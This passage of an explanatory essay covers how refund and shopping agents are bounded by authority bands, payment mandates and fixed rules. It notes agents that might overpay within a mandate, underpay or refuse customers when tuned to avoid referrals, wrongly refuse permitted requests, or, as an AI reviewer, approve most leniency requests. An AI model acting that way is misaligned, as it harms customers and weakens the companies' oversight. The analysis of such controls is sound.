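Companies can already use Amazon's contact-centre service to let voice agents look up orders and process refunds, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (November 2025). A more cautious feature, described in AWS's *Amazon Connect now provides real time AI-powered overviews and recommended next actions* (February 2026), summarizes a refund request and suggests next steps to a human employee.

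Amazon's Resolutions feature, from November 2026, lets an agent handle a customer's problem from start to finish within an authority band, with an ask-first band above it. Releasebot's *Amazon Connect Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces Amazon's description, in which agents follow plans based on a company's written procedures and human specialists handle approvals and exceptions. If a customer receives the wrong item, the agent can verify the order, arrange the return and issue the refund. According to Wheatley's *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (2026), the agent hands the case to a person only if the refund exceeds the company's pre-approved limit or the case needs human judgment.

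Another Amazon service gives the agent less control. The agent decides when to start a refund and supplies the order number and the reason. The eligibility check, the manager's approval and the payment then follow in a sequence the company sets, as Choi (2026) reports in *AWS, 기업 AI 에이전트에 업무 절차 연결 지원*. If the company takes the refund amount from the order record, the agent can't inflate it. The agent could still pass on a customer's false reason, so the eligibility check should use the company's own records where possible.

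Other products also combine language models with fixed rules. Fin's procedures mix plain-language instructions with fixed controls, for example to check whether a customer qualifies for a refund. The company argues that decision trees alone become unmanageable, since a process with five systems that each have three states has 243 paths. On 1 December 2026, Amazon announced a preview of Greenlight, which keeps agents within rules they can't change, according to Faisal (2026), in *AWS re:Invent*.

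For shopping agents, the equivalent is a payment mandate, a record of what the user has authorized the agent to buy. The payment formats described earlier do this. If a mandate allows up to $115 at one shop until Friday, the payment system can refuse a charge that is for $120, from a different shop or made on Saturday. The agent could still overpay within those terms.

### The costs of strictness

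Asking a person to approve a small payment can cost more than it saves. If each review costs $5 in staff time, checking $15 vouchers saves money only if the reviewer rejects more than a third of them. The customer also has to wait, which may do more harm than an unnecessary voucher. An ask-first band therefore makes more sense for a $150 payment than for a $15 one.

LoMASA's test suggests that a strict system can create a lot of work. In 1,512 simulated decisions, its fixed rules sent 42.5% to a manager. Another 19.5% went to the salesperson because the models used, Qwen3.6-35B and Qwen3.8-27B, were uncertain. The system settled only 38% without the salesperson or a fixed rule.

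Among that 38%, LoMASA made 15 commitments whose margin fell below the minimum the next day, compared with 26 for the fixed rules alone. It did this by sending 53 of the decisions to the manager, though only 11 needed to be sent. Liu and Du didn't include the manager's time in their results, so it is unclear whether the improvement was worth the extra work.

When about four out of five requests are unnecessary, a manager may develop approval fatigue and start approving them without reading them. The ask-first band can then become useless, even though every payment is still recorded as approved. A company can test for this by occasionally sending reviewers a request they should reject. Using a language model as the reviewer may not help, since the manager agent in Anthropic's shop approved most requests for leniency.

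An agent would make fewer requests if it asked only when something specific was missing, as the separate checking model did in the shopping study by Shimizu and colleagues. It could also use personal policy cards like theirs to determine which purchases a particular shopper wants to approve.

Companies may also discourage agents from referring cases to people. Wheatley reports that Amazon's new evaluation tools help identify agents that refer too many. This is useful if the referrals are unnecessary, but an agent tuned to make fewer referrals overall may learn to pay $200 when the case calls for $230, or to refuse the customer. The company should therefore count justified referrals separately from unnecessary ones.

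Strict rules can also cause wrongful refusals, which don't appear in the payment records. A coding mistake is especially harmful because it causes every customer in the same situation to be refused. A rule may also correctly block a request that the agent could easily fix. In the τ²-Bench test of the 16 coded rules, the agent tried to change flights on a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids. The policy would have allowed the change if the agent had upgraded the ticket first. If the tool returns the reason for a refusal, the agent can correct this kind of mistake instead of turning the customer away.
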